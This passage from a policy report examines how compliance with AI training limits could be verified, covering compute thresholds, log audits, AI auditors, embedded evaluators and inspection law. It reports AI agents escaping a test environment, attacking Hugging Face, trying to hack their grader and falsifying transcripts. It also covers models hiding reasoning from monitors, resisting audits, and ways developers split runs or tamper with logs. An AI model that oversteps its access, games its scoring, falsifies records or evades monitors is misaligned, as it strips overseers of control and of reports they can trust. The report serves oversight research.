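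The two-year deadline also assumes a treaty that slows AI research. Parshall calculates that at today's pace of research, a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting. To finish in that time, a developer would need about five times as many islands. Inspectors would have about a fifth of the time to find one, so the yearly rate of visits they need would hardly change.

The study leaves out electricity generated off the grid, which is a serious gap. A small diesel generator can supply 26 kilowatts, and much larger hidden supplies may also be possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the needs of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. The method also relies on grid data being reported honestly, so it is better suited to a national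 regulator investigating a company than to an outside auditor investigating a government.

### What ten megawatts can train

Satellites may miss a site just under 10 megawatts. By Parshall's figures, an air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips uses about 18 kilowatts, including cooling, and is as fast as 18 H100s. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per H100 assumed earlier, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take

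servers = 10,000 kW / 18 kW ≈ 555

chips = 555 × 8 ≈ 4,440, equal to about 10,000 H100s

days = 10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 290.

One site that satellites might miss could therefore finish the run in under ten months. Training with 8-bit numbers, as Parshall assumes, would halve that to about 145 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would take four years, or two with 8-bit numbers.

If the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case were at least as fast as B200 servers, they could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about four months using a little over two megawatts. The problem grows as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a site can do more computing every year while staying under 10 megawatts.

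### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can use spies, intercepted messages and leaks, which don't depend on a building's size or power supply. Scher and Thiergart consider human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors, highly feasible and ready for use in less than a year. Public information gives little idea of how small a site the agencies could find. A government may refuse to share its evidence if that would expose the source. An international auditor would then have to treat the tip as a reason to inspect.

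Splitting a training run among small sites reduces the number of witnesses at each site but increases the total. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip island needs about one repair visit a year, so 131 islands would keep at least one or two technicians busy. Electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might also notice something.

### Many small sites

| Method | One site of 10 megawatts or more | Many sites of 16 chips |
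|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Works for new chips; older ones may be missing from the records | Still works chip by chip, but small thefts are easier to hide |
| Timed location checks | Show the region if the chip replies | The same, with far more addresses to search |
| Satellite and heat images | Good unless the operator conceals the site | Almost useless |
| Electricity accounts | Good on the grid, if the utility is honest | Good for islands with their own meters; random visits needed for the rest |
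| National intelligence | Many staff and suppliers at one place | Few people at each site, but more hosts and repair visits |

Chip tracking is the most promising way to find small sites because it doesn't depend on what a building looks like. Koopmanschap and Barten find no site size at which it stops working in principle. It can't recover chips that disappeared before tracking began, but it could stop the hidden stock from growing, and the chips already hidden would gradually wear out and fall behind newer ones.

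## Automated checks on training logs and unfinished models

A developer that rents its chips is much easier to check than one that keeps them in a hidden building, because the cloud company already counts chip-hours for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor and control AI chips, and classes these billing records as usable now. The records show which chips a customer rented, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the chips used. Software can read these records, and a developer's own job schedules, code and access logs, without any new hardware.

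### Counting chip-hours in the cloud

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A cloud company doesn't know how many operations a customer's program performs, but it can calculate the most that the chips could have done. An H100 at its full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second does 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so the threshold corresponds to at least

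10²⁵ / (3.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours.

At the more realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run would take about 6.9 million chip-hours. A customer whose usage falls between the two figures may or may not have crossed the threshold, and one whose usage is far above them may only be running inference.

Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without looking at customers' data or code. A warning at half the lower threshold would also account for training with 8-bit numbers, which can be twice as fast. A customer with 10,000 H100s would trigger it after about six days.

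The cloud company then has to find out whether the work is training. Ansari cites software that used power, network traffic and chip activity to identify training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That figure comes from customers with no reason to hide anything. Disguising the work would probably lower the accuracy, as it did in Rahman and Tajdari's tests.

Each cloud company sees only its own customers, and none sees what happens in a developer's own data centre. Ansari found that the EU's rules, an American executive order revoked in 2025, and Britain's voluntary approach all relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check.

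### Splitting work between accounts

A customer can stay under a threshold by splitting a run across accounts or cloud companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid a report. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could appear as three jobs of 4 × 10²⁴, each starting from the previous job's weights. They consider this the easiest form of splitting because the technical work hardly changes. Customers could also spread a run across accounts as Parshall's islands do. The experiments Seferis and Fist cite did this with about 500 times less communication than usual, but only for models of up to a billion weights.

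One proposed remedy is to add up cloud usage by customer instead of by account. Cloud companies would verify who their customers are and report large jobs to a central body, using codes in place of names. The scheme depends on fewer than ten cloud companies being able to host a frontier run. It also assumes that developers won't wait much more than 18 months for a model, so checks that forced a cheating developer to take three years would count as a success.

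Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but cloud companies share such reports only to a limited extent today, and several governments would have to cooperate. A customer using front companies could also pass the identity checks. Software might still link the customer's jobs by looking for data transfers of matching size, since a later job has to start by loading the weights that an earlier one produced, and cloud companies already record how much data enters and leaves.

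### Reading the developer's own records

At a developer's own site, an auditor can have software compare several kinds of record with the filed plan and with one another.

| Record | What software can look for | How the record could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Job schedule | Large jobs missing from the plan; unexplained chip-hours | Staff start a job outside the scheduler |
| Code changes | A larger model, a new way of scoring answers | The run uses a private copy of the code |
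| Data changes | Files whose hashes differ from the declared ones | Staff swap the data after the check |
| Access logs | Copying of weights; somebody switching off a monitor | An administrator deletes entries |
| Checkpoints | Gaps in the series; weights from another run | Staff save checkpoints elsewhere |

A mistake at OpenAI shows why code changes deserve attention. During reinforcement learning, the company's software accidentally scored some models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Scoring this reasoning can teach a model to make it look harmless, which makes it less useful for monitoring. In *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research raised the concern that companies may lack the practices to stop such errors before they affect several frontier models. An automated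 rule could have blocked any code change that passed the reasoning to the scoring program. Because OpenAI wanted to avoid this mistake, the check would have needed only an honest log.

### From a log entry to a decision

OpenAI's current monitoring shows how an automated alert can reach a person. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system, which the company expanded after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Suppose that a model in reinforcement learning tries to enter a computer system it has no permission to use:

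1. The software logs the attempt, and detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token flag it.
2. More powerful AI systems examine the action, the model's available reasoning and everything else it did in that session.
3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security violation looks likely, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

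OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. The human response is the most useful step for a regulator to copy, because the run stops when staff are unsure.

OpenAI built this system to catch its models misbehaving, but an auditor could use the same sequence to catch a developer breaking a rule. The auditor could start with a job on 2,000 chips that isn't in any plan, for example. Software would compare the job's code and data with the work the developer declared, and a person would ask the developer to explain any difference.

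The developer could interfere at every stage. It could leave the job out of the monitoring, and the auditor might mistake the lack of alerts for compliance. This can also happen without intent to deceive. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training and inference runs that used tools. An administrator could delete the log entry or make the detector less sensitive. Staff who wanted the run to continue could dismiss the alert as a false alarm.

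If the auditor receives a hash of each log entry as soon as it is written, the auditor can detect later changes. Hashes don't reveal entries that the software never wrote, so the auditor also has to compare the list of monitored jobs with a count of chip-hours from another source, such as a cloud company's bill. The auditor can test the detectors by planting harmless violations without warning, and can review a random sample of the alerts that staff dismissed.

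### Why testing the finished model is too late

Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. Apollo, a company that tests AI models for deception, points out that developers use new models internally long before the public can. During that time, a misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) might interfere with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on the developer's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model can't reveal how good those controls are. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

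Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) makes a related argument that scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, is likely to be substantially easier to detect during training, though Apollo is very uncertain about this. Testers would miss a scheming model only if it chose well when to scheme and nobody could follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might choose less well, or its reasoning might be easier to follow. Apollo plans to carry out training-run assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

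There is some evidence that unwanted traits develop during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI in which models, as reinforcement learning went on, increasingly favoured what the scoring program rewarded over what users asked for. This makes it worthwhile to test models during training, though it doesn't show that they learn to hide the trait before training ends.

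Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment:

- **Checkpoint tests.** The developer runs a fixed set of tests and returns the results, or lets the assessor question the checkpoints directly, which allows follow-up questions.
- **Data inspections.** The assessor studies the training data, tasks and scoring programs. To limit what leaves the company, the two sides could pick neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and examine only the data used between them.
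- **Process reviews.** The developer records each problem its staff noticed and how they responded. If they kept training away alarming chains of thought, the final model's harmless-looking reasoning would be weak evidence.

Apollo doesn't expect these assessments to delay releases, because testers can work during the training run. An auditor enforcing a limit on capabilities can also use checkpoint tests to get results while there is still time to stop the run. But the auditor sees only the checkpoints that the developer keeps and hands over.

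Developers now describe testing and monitoring during training as part of their safety work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring, and in August it was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, lists monitoring during training alongside fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic's risk update for its Mythos model also refers to "training monitoring". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI will show Apollo selected checkpoints, training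 data and records of interventions.

Monitors may learn less from a model's written reasoning in future. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning can also give models more control over what they write. The researchers expect both changes to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

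### AI systems as auditors

People can't read all the logs and test results that a frontier run produces, so AI systems will have to do most of the first review. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested this on a service that lets customers train a developer's model further on their own data. The auditor, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with special tools, gave each training job a risk score from 0 to 10. It examined eight harmful models, whose training data passed ordinary content filters, and five harmless ones. It audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

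| What the AI auditor could use | Harmful jobs detected with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both, plus a harm test it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including data summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Access to the training data helped the auditor a lot. Some of the models gave harmful answers only to requests written in a secret code. The auditor learned the code from the data and used it to question the model, which a tester without the data could hardly have done. With the data alone, the auditor had trouble when only 1% of the examples were harmful.

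The main result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, depends heavily on a single audit. There were only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so a 1% rate means one false alarm, and allowing none cuts detection to 6.2%. Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were also partly justified, because ordinary further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

Even at the better rate, most alarms would be false if harmful jobs were rare. If ten of 10,000 jobs were harmful, the auditor would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. Its alarms could help people decide which jobs to investigate, but wouldn't be enough to justify punishing anyone.

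Reviews of agents' logs have a similar problem. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), an AI reviewer detected 81.5% of unsafe logs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. When the researchers used simple rules to decide when the reviewer should look, in order to save money, detection fell to 37.0% and false alarms rose slightly. After an AI system tuned the rules and the reviewer's instructions, detection rose to 72.8%, false alarms fell to 5.9%, and the review used about 70% fewer tokens than the full version. An auditor who uses a filter to save money therefore needs to test it on known violations first.

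AI auditors also do worse on models trained to resist them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator did better on models that had learned the behaviour from written documents than on those that had learned it from demonstrations, and it did worse when the training against confession was stronger. A good detection rate on easy models could therefore lead an auditor to overestimate how well the investigator would do on harder ones.

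Deeper access to a model may help auditors find hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that briefly retrains 3% to 25% of a model's weights on a suspected behaviour, which brings it out more strongly in models that already have it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were compared with. The auditor has to know which behaviour to look for and be able to change a copy of the weights, which developers rarely allow outsiders to do.

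### Internal auditors

A company's own audit department could run many of these checks without sharing secrets with outsiders. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. The team could audit the models, the surrounding systems or the company's decision-making. Checks on logs and monitors are part of the systems audit, which Gomez and colleagues expect to stay valid longer than model tests and to need less specialised AI knowledge.

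By one estimate, major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so an annual audit could miss two releases out of three. More frequent or continuous audits would solve that but take up more of the developers' time. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance about how they manage serious risks, but they can decide who does the work. One option is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and controls what each of them sees.

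Internal auditors would probably be good at finding careless record-keeping, but a board that had approved a prohibited run could ignore them. An outside auditor could still save time by using the internal auditors' work and repeating a random part of it.

### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* specify how much access an outside auditor needs before others can rely on the auditor's conclusion. Each level adds to the access required at the previous level.

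| Level | Added access | Added checks | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of a model; written statements about training | Tests for dangerous capabilities; interviews with key staff | Already feasible |
| 2: moderate | Samples of training logs and data; records of compute use | Repeating some of the company's tests; confirming that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
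| 3: high | All weights and training data; detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Continuous monitoring; automated searches for undisclosed training | Perhaps early 2027, with major investment |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; short-notice visits | Several independent teams; hardware tests; attempts to defeat the auditors' own methods | Perhaps late 2027, with major investment |

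The paper placed the best practice then at level 1. It recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo includes several kinds of level 2 access, but only for selected models and questions. This matters because an accurate audit of one well-behaved model can still mislead people about the company, which may have dozens of other checkpoints, internal models and versions for particular customers.

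Most of the log checks in this section would fit level 2, where a company can still choose what to leave out. For the highest levels, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends rewards for whistleblowers, random samples of logs and an account of all compute. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it.

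## Evaluators working inside AI companies

AI companies have rarely given outsiders the access to records, systems and staff that the higher levels of assurance require. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a company, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access as an employee. Resident inspectors have long worked this way at American nuclear plants, but nobody tried it at a frontier AI developer until March 2026.

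### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks. The evaluator tested part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, which are AI models that do work such as coding with little supervision. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses, including some activity that the monitors didn't cover. METR called one weakness "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it. Anthropic quickly fixed some of the serious problems.

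The trial covered only some of the monitors, and METR doesn't report testing whether staff reviewed alerts in time. METR and Anthropic made only tentative plans for a follow-up. The trial also concerned agents rather than training runs. But internal agents may be able to start training runs themselves, so an auditor who wants to know everything a company trains has to know what its agents are doing.

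### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of internal models when they escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

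OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. High coverage provides little assurance if the most dangerous work is unmonitored.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six, because early drafts of their report raised questions they had to go back and settle. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, far too many to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. These were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run, about as much as *Frontier AI Auditing* expects an entire audit at its lowest level to cost.

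The investigators found that one of the agents' main motives was to learn how the scoring program worked. They also found that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and that agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. An auditor who reads logs therefore has to consider tampering by the AI as well as by the developer.

The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, apart from an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

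### The September pledges

In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. As a first step, he proposed that each company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. According to Charnock and colleagues, he promised the evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

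His main reason was that a company's promise to slow down is worth little if outsiders can't check it. He also cited the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. OpenAI had already said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invites outside assessments because they help to validate safety claims, guard against blind spots and make risks more transparent. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company followed Altman's pledge with seven principles for assessors, one of which is to give OpenAI time to fix problems before publishing.

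### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
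| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Can sample checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records, and sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; cannot publish results about internal-only models |

METR's assignment comes closest to an audit of a training run. It could reveal a lot about how that run went, but it covers only one run, so it can't show what else OpenAI trained.

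Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since OpenAI made them voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, and doesn't mention the pledge. The assessors' statements support this criticism. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

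In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that by her reading only two of the four assessors may talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

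A dispute about scope followed within three weeks. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to Apollo's head of research, OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). The agreement evidently left its most important term, the scope of the assignment, open to two readings.

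### Seven choices

Charnock and colleagues published their study in September, before OpenAI signed these agreements. They identify seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any system or practice that affects risk | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and model alignment |
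| Access | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes; scheduled reviews where continuous work isn't yet possible |
| Terms | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them beforehand |
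| Publication | Nothing, a notice that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | No procedure, or referral to a senior employee, the board or a government body | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board; later, a government body for the worst cases |

The recommended scope leaves out some of the information an auditor of training runs most needs, such as a complete list of runs and the compute each one used. Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks of AI that companies use internally, and suggest that evaluators could later check promises to slow development. An agreement to enforce a compute threshold would have to include the list of runs and their compute use from the start.

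The main argument for continuous assessment is that AI companies change their models, tools and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. Evaluators who stay can also investigate an incident immediately and check months later that repairs still work. A visit of set length is easier to plan and pay for, but it may end just as the evaluators find something interesting. A visit with a flexible end date avoids that problem, though the two sides may disagree about when the evaluators have seen enough.

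Unannounced visits show how a company normally works, before anyone can tidy the records. They are hard to arrange because evaluators need vetting, secure laptops and supervision, and a visit might force the company to pause a large training run. Continuous access would remove most of these obstacles. An evaluator who already has a desk and a login could pick a job log at random and ask staff about it the same morning.

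Quarterly reports would be more frequent than most audits, but a large run can start and finish between two of them. Outsiders can therefore use public reports to hold a company to account after a run, but stopping one depends on escalation. METR could not halt anything itself in its trial at Anthropic, and there was apparently no formal procedure if the company refused to fix a problem. Transluce cannot halt anything at OpenAI either, but it can take disagreements about its access or redactions to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

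Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the final say over their published reports. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether any cuts affected their conclusions. The developer would also publish its plans for acting on the recommendations. Some developers may ask for an exit clause that lets them block publication. Allowing this might persuade more companies to take part, but those with the worst results would have the most reason to use the clause.

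OpenAI's agreements follow some of this advice. Apollo must accept the removal of confidential evidence, but OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, and will give the committee an unredacted report. Other companies could easily allow the same kind of list, and readers could use it to judge how much to trust a report.

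### What people on site can learn

A power meter can show that a hall full of chips is training, and a job log can show who started the work. The staff who built and run the systems know things that neither can show, such as why a run was restarted forty times, whether a missing log was an accident, and which of the company's written rules people ignore, and often nobody has written these things down.

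Charnock and colleagues suggest interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations and attendance at meetings. For an earlier report, METR sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and learned things that weren't public. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood asked how the company had compiled the data they were analysing, then requested a fuller set of transcripts. An evaluator who had only received the files might not have known anything was missing.

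Evaluators can also look for undeclared runs by separately asking several engineers what the largest jobs were last month, then comparing their answers with the schedule and the chip-hour accounts. The company would need many people to tell the same lie to hide a large run from this check.

Interviews can also help check whether a company is keeping a promise not to train. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has postponed its next frontier pre-training run until at least January 2027. The postponement would be hard to confirm with outside instruments, because experiments and other training continue on the same chips. Someone who could read the job schedule and talk to the pre-training team could probably confirm it within days.

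Evaluators inside a company can also look for training mistakes. Anthropic has disclosed that in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error made the reward depend partly on the model's private reasoning, much like the mistake at OpenAI described in Section 8. A tester who had access only to the finished model would have had little chance of tracing its behaviour to that error.

Employees may tell an on-site evaluator about concerns they haven't raised with their managers. The evaluator is easier to approach than a government office, and can often check their claims against company records. But some staff will say less when an outsider is present, or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluator can't see.

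OpenAI's rules make confidential tips difficult. The company has a list of employees approved to speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, although it can ask for more people to be added to the list. An employee who wants to report a hidden training run is unlikely to accept those conditions. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

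These restrictions protect OpenAI from rumours or trade secrets appearing in a public report, but they also mean the programme can't replace a separate channel for whistleblowers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements with evaluators should preserve any legal right to blow the whistle, so that a promise of confidentiality doesn't prevent a lawful disclosure. A regulator could go further by giving employees a way to reach evaluators without the company's knowledge.

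### Access is not evidence

The main objection to treating these programmes as a solution is that an evaluator may have a desk, a laptop and a hundred thousand log files and still be unable to tell whether a company is following the rules. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) summarises this objection.

During their investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could ask for better data because they were on site. But the transcripts they analysed were still incomplete and partly falsified, which limited how reliable their conclusions could be.

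Even full access is of limited use without good tests. Anthropic has full access to its own models, yet Charnock and colleagues report that its automated alignment tests detected no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus. The same model was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An outside evaluator relying on the same tests would probably have missed the problem too.

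Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising each assessment around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. At OpenAI, Apollo is due to test four:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

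Having specific claims to check helps the evaluators know what to ask for and interpret a refusal. If OpenAI withheld the training data, for example, Apollo would have to report that it couldn't determine whether the first claim was true, whereas a general tour of the company wouldn't lead to such a finding.

The same approach would suit rules about training. A developer could claim that it had started no run above 10²⁶ FLOP since a certain date, and the evaluators would need the job logs, a count of all the company's chips and interviews with the staff who allocate them. They would still have to rely on the methods in earlier sections to find chips that the company had left off its list, because working in a San Francisco office doesn't help an evaluator see what is in a data centre in another state, or learn of one that the staff they meet don't know about.

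### Dependence, secrets and scarce staff

Evaluators depend on their host companies for access, information and usually future invitations. The auditors in Gujarat (Section 3) under-reported pollution when factories chose and paid them, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a similar reason to be lenient. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess. Evaluators should also never accept payment that depends on the result.

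Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI pays for compute and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well help OpenAI train safer models, but the public shouldn't count that as independent checking.

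Evaluators face financial pressure, and they can also grow too close to the company hosting them, as resident inspectors can at nuclear reactors. When there are too few evaluators to rotate, colleagues who don't work at the company can review their findings.

Developers worry more about leaks. An evaluator may overhear conversations or notice research unrelated to the assessment, and it is hard to control what people remember. Companies can require evaluators to use company laptops, check any material before it leaves the building, keep evaluators away from unrelated projects and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. Working on site can also be safer than remote testing, which requires the developer to make sensitive systems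 available over the internet.

Legal exposure is harder to avoid, because a court could order an AI company to hand over an evaluator's frank report. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If evaluators were voluntary, only companies that accepted them would take this risk, which is an argument for making them compulsory for every large developer.

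The shortage of qualified people may limit these programmes more than anything else. If Apollo's six evaluators work full time for four months, they will spend about 35 times as many hours at OpenAI as METR's evaluator spent at Anthropic, and still cover only part of one company's work. Permanent teams of six at five developers would need 30 people, far fewer than the IAEA's core group of inspectors. But Charnock and colleagues expect some of the work to require the skills of a senior alignment researcher, and AI companies can pay such people much more than a non-profit can.

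A few organisations currently carry out most evaluations inside AI companies. METR has done on-site assessments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one mistaken method could affect the public's view of two leading developers. METR also holds confidential information about these two competitors. Training more evaluators would reduce both problems, but it will take time, and each new evaluator will need a company willing to grant access.

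## Legal powers to inspect, and limits on the inspectors

An AI company can withdraw the access it gives evaluators unless a law requires it to continue. As of early December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States gives inspectors an express right to enter a data centre while a model is training. The European Commission's powers come closest, because it can demand documents about training and fine a developer that withholds them. American states require certain disclosures, and the federal government relies mostly on agreements.

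### Powers in force

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's technical documentation, which must cover the training process, the data and the compute used. If the documents aren't enough, or the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to fix a problem or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

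Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies plan large runs well in advance, so the notice can arrive early enough for the Commission to ask questions. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market, so the Commission's powers are weakest over a model that a developer trains and keeps to itself. None of these articles provides for stopping a training run.

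California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require outside audits or give officials access to training runs. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Post-training of the largest K2 model took 13.3 days, so a similar stage could start and finish before a 15-day report was due.

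New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares them with California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting limit to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, which improves on self-reporting but can miss whole training runs (Section 1).

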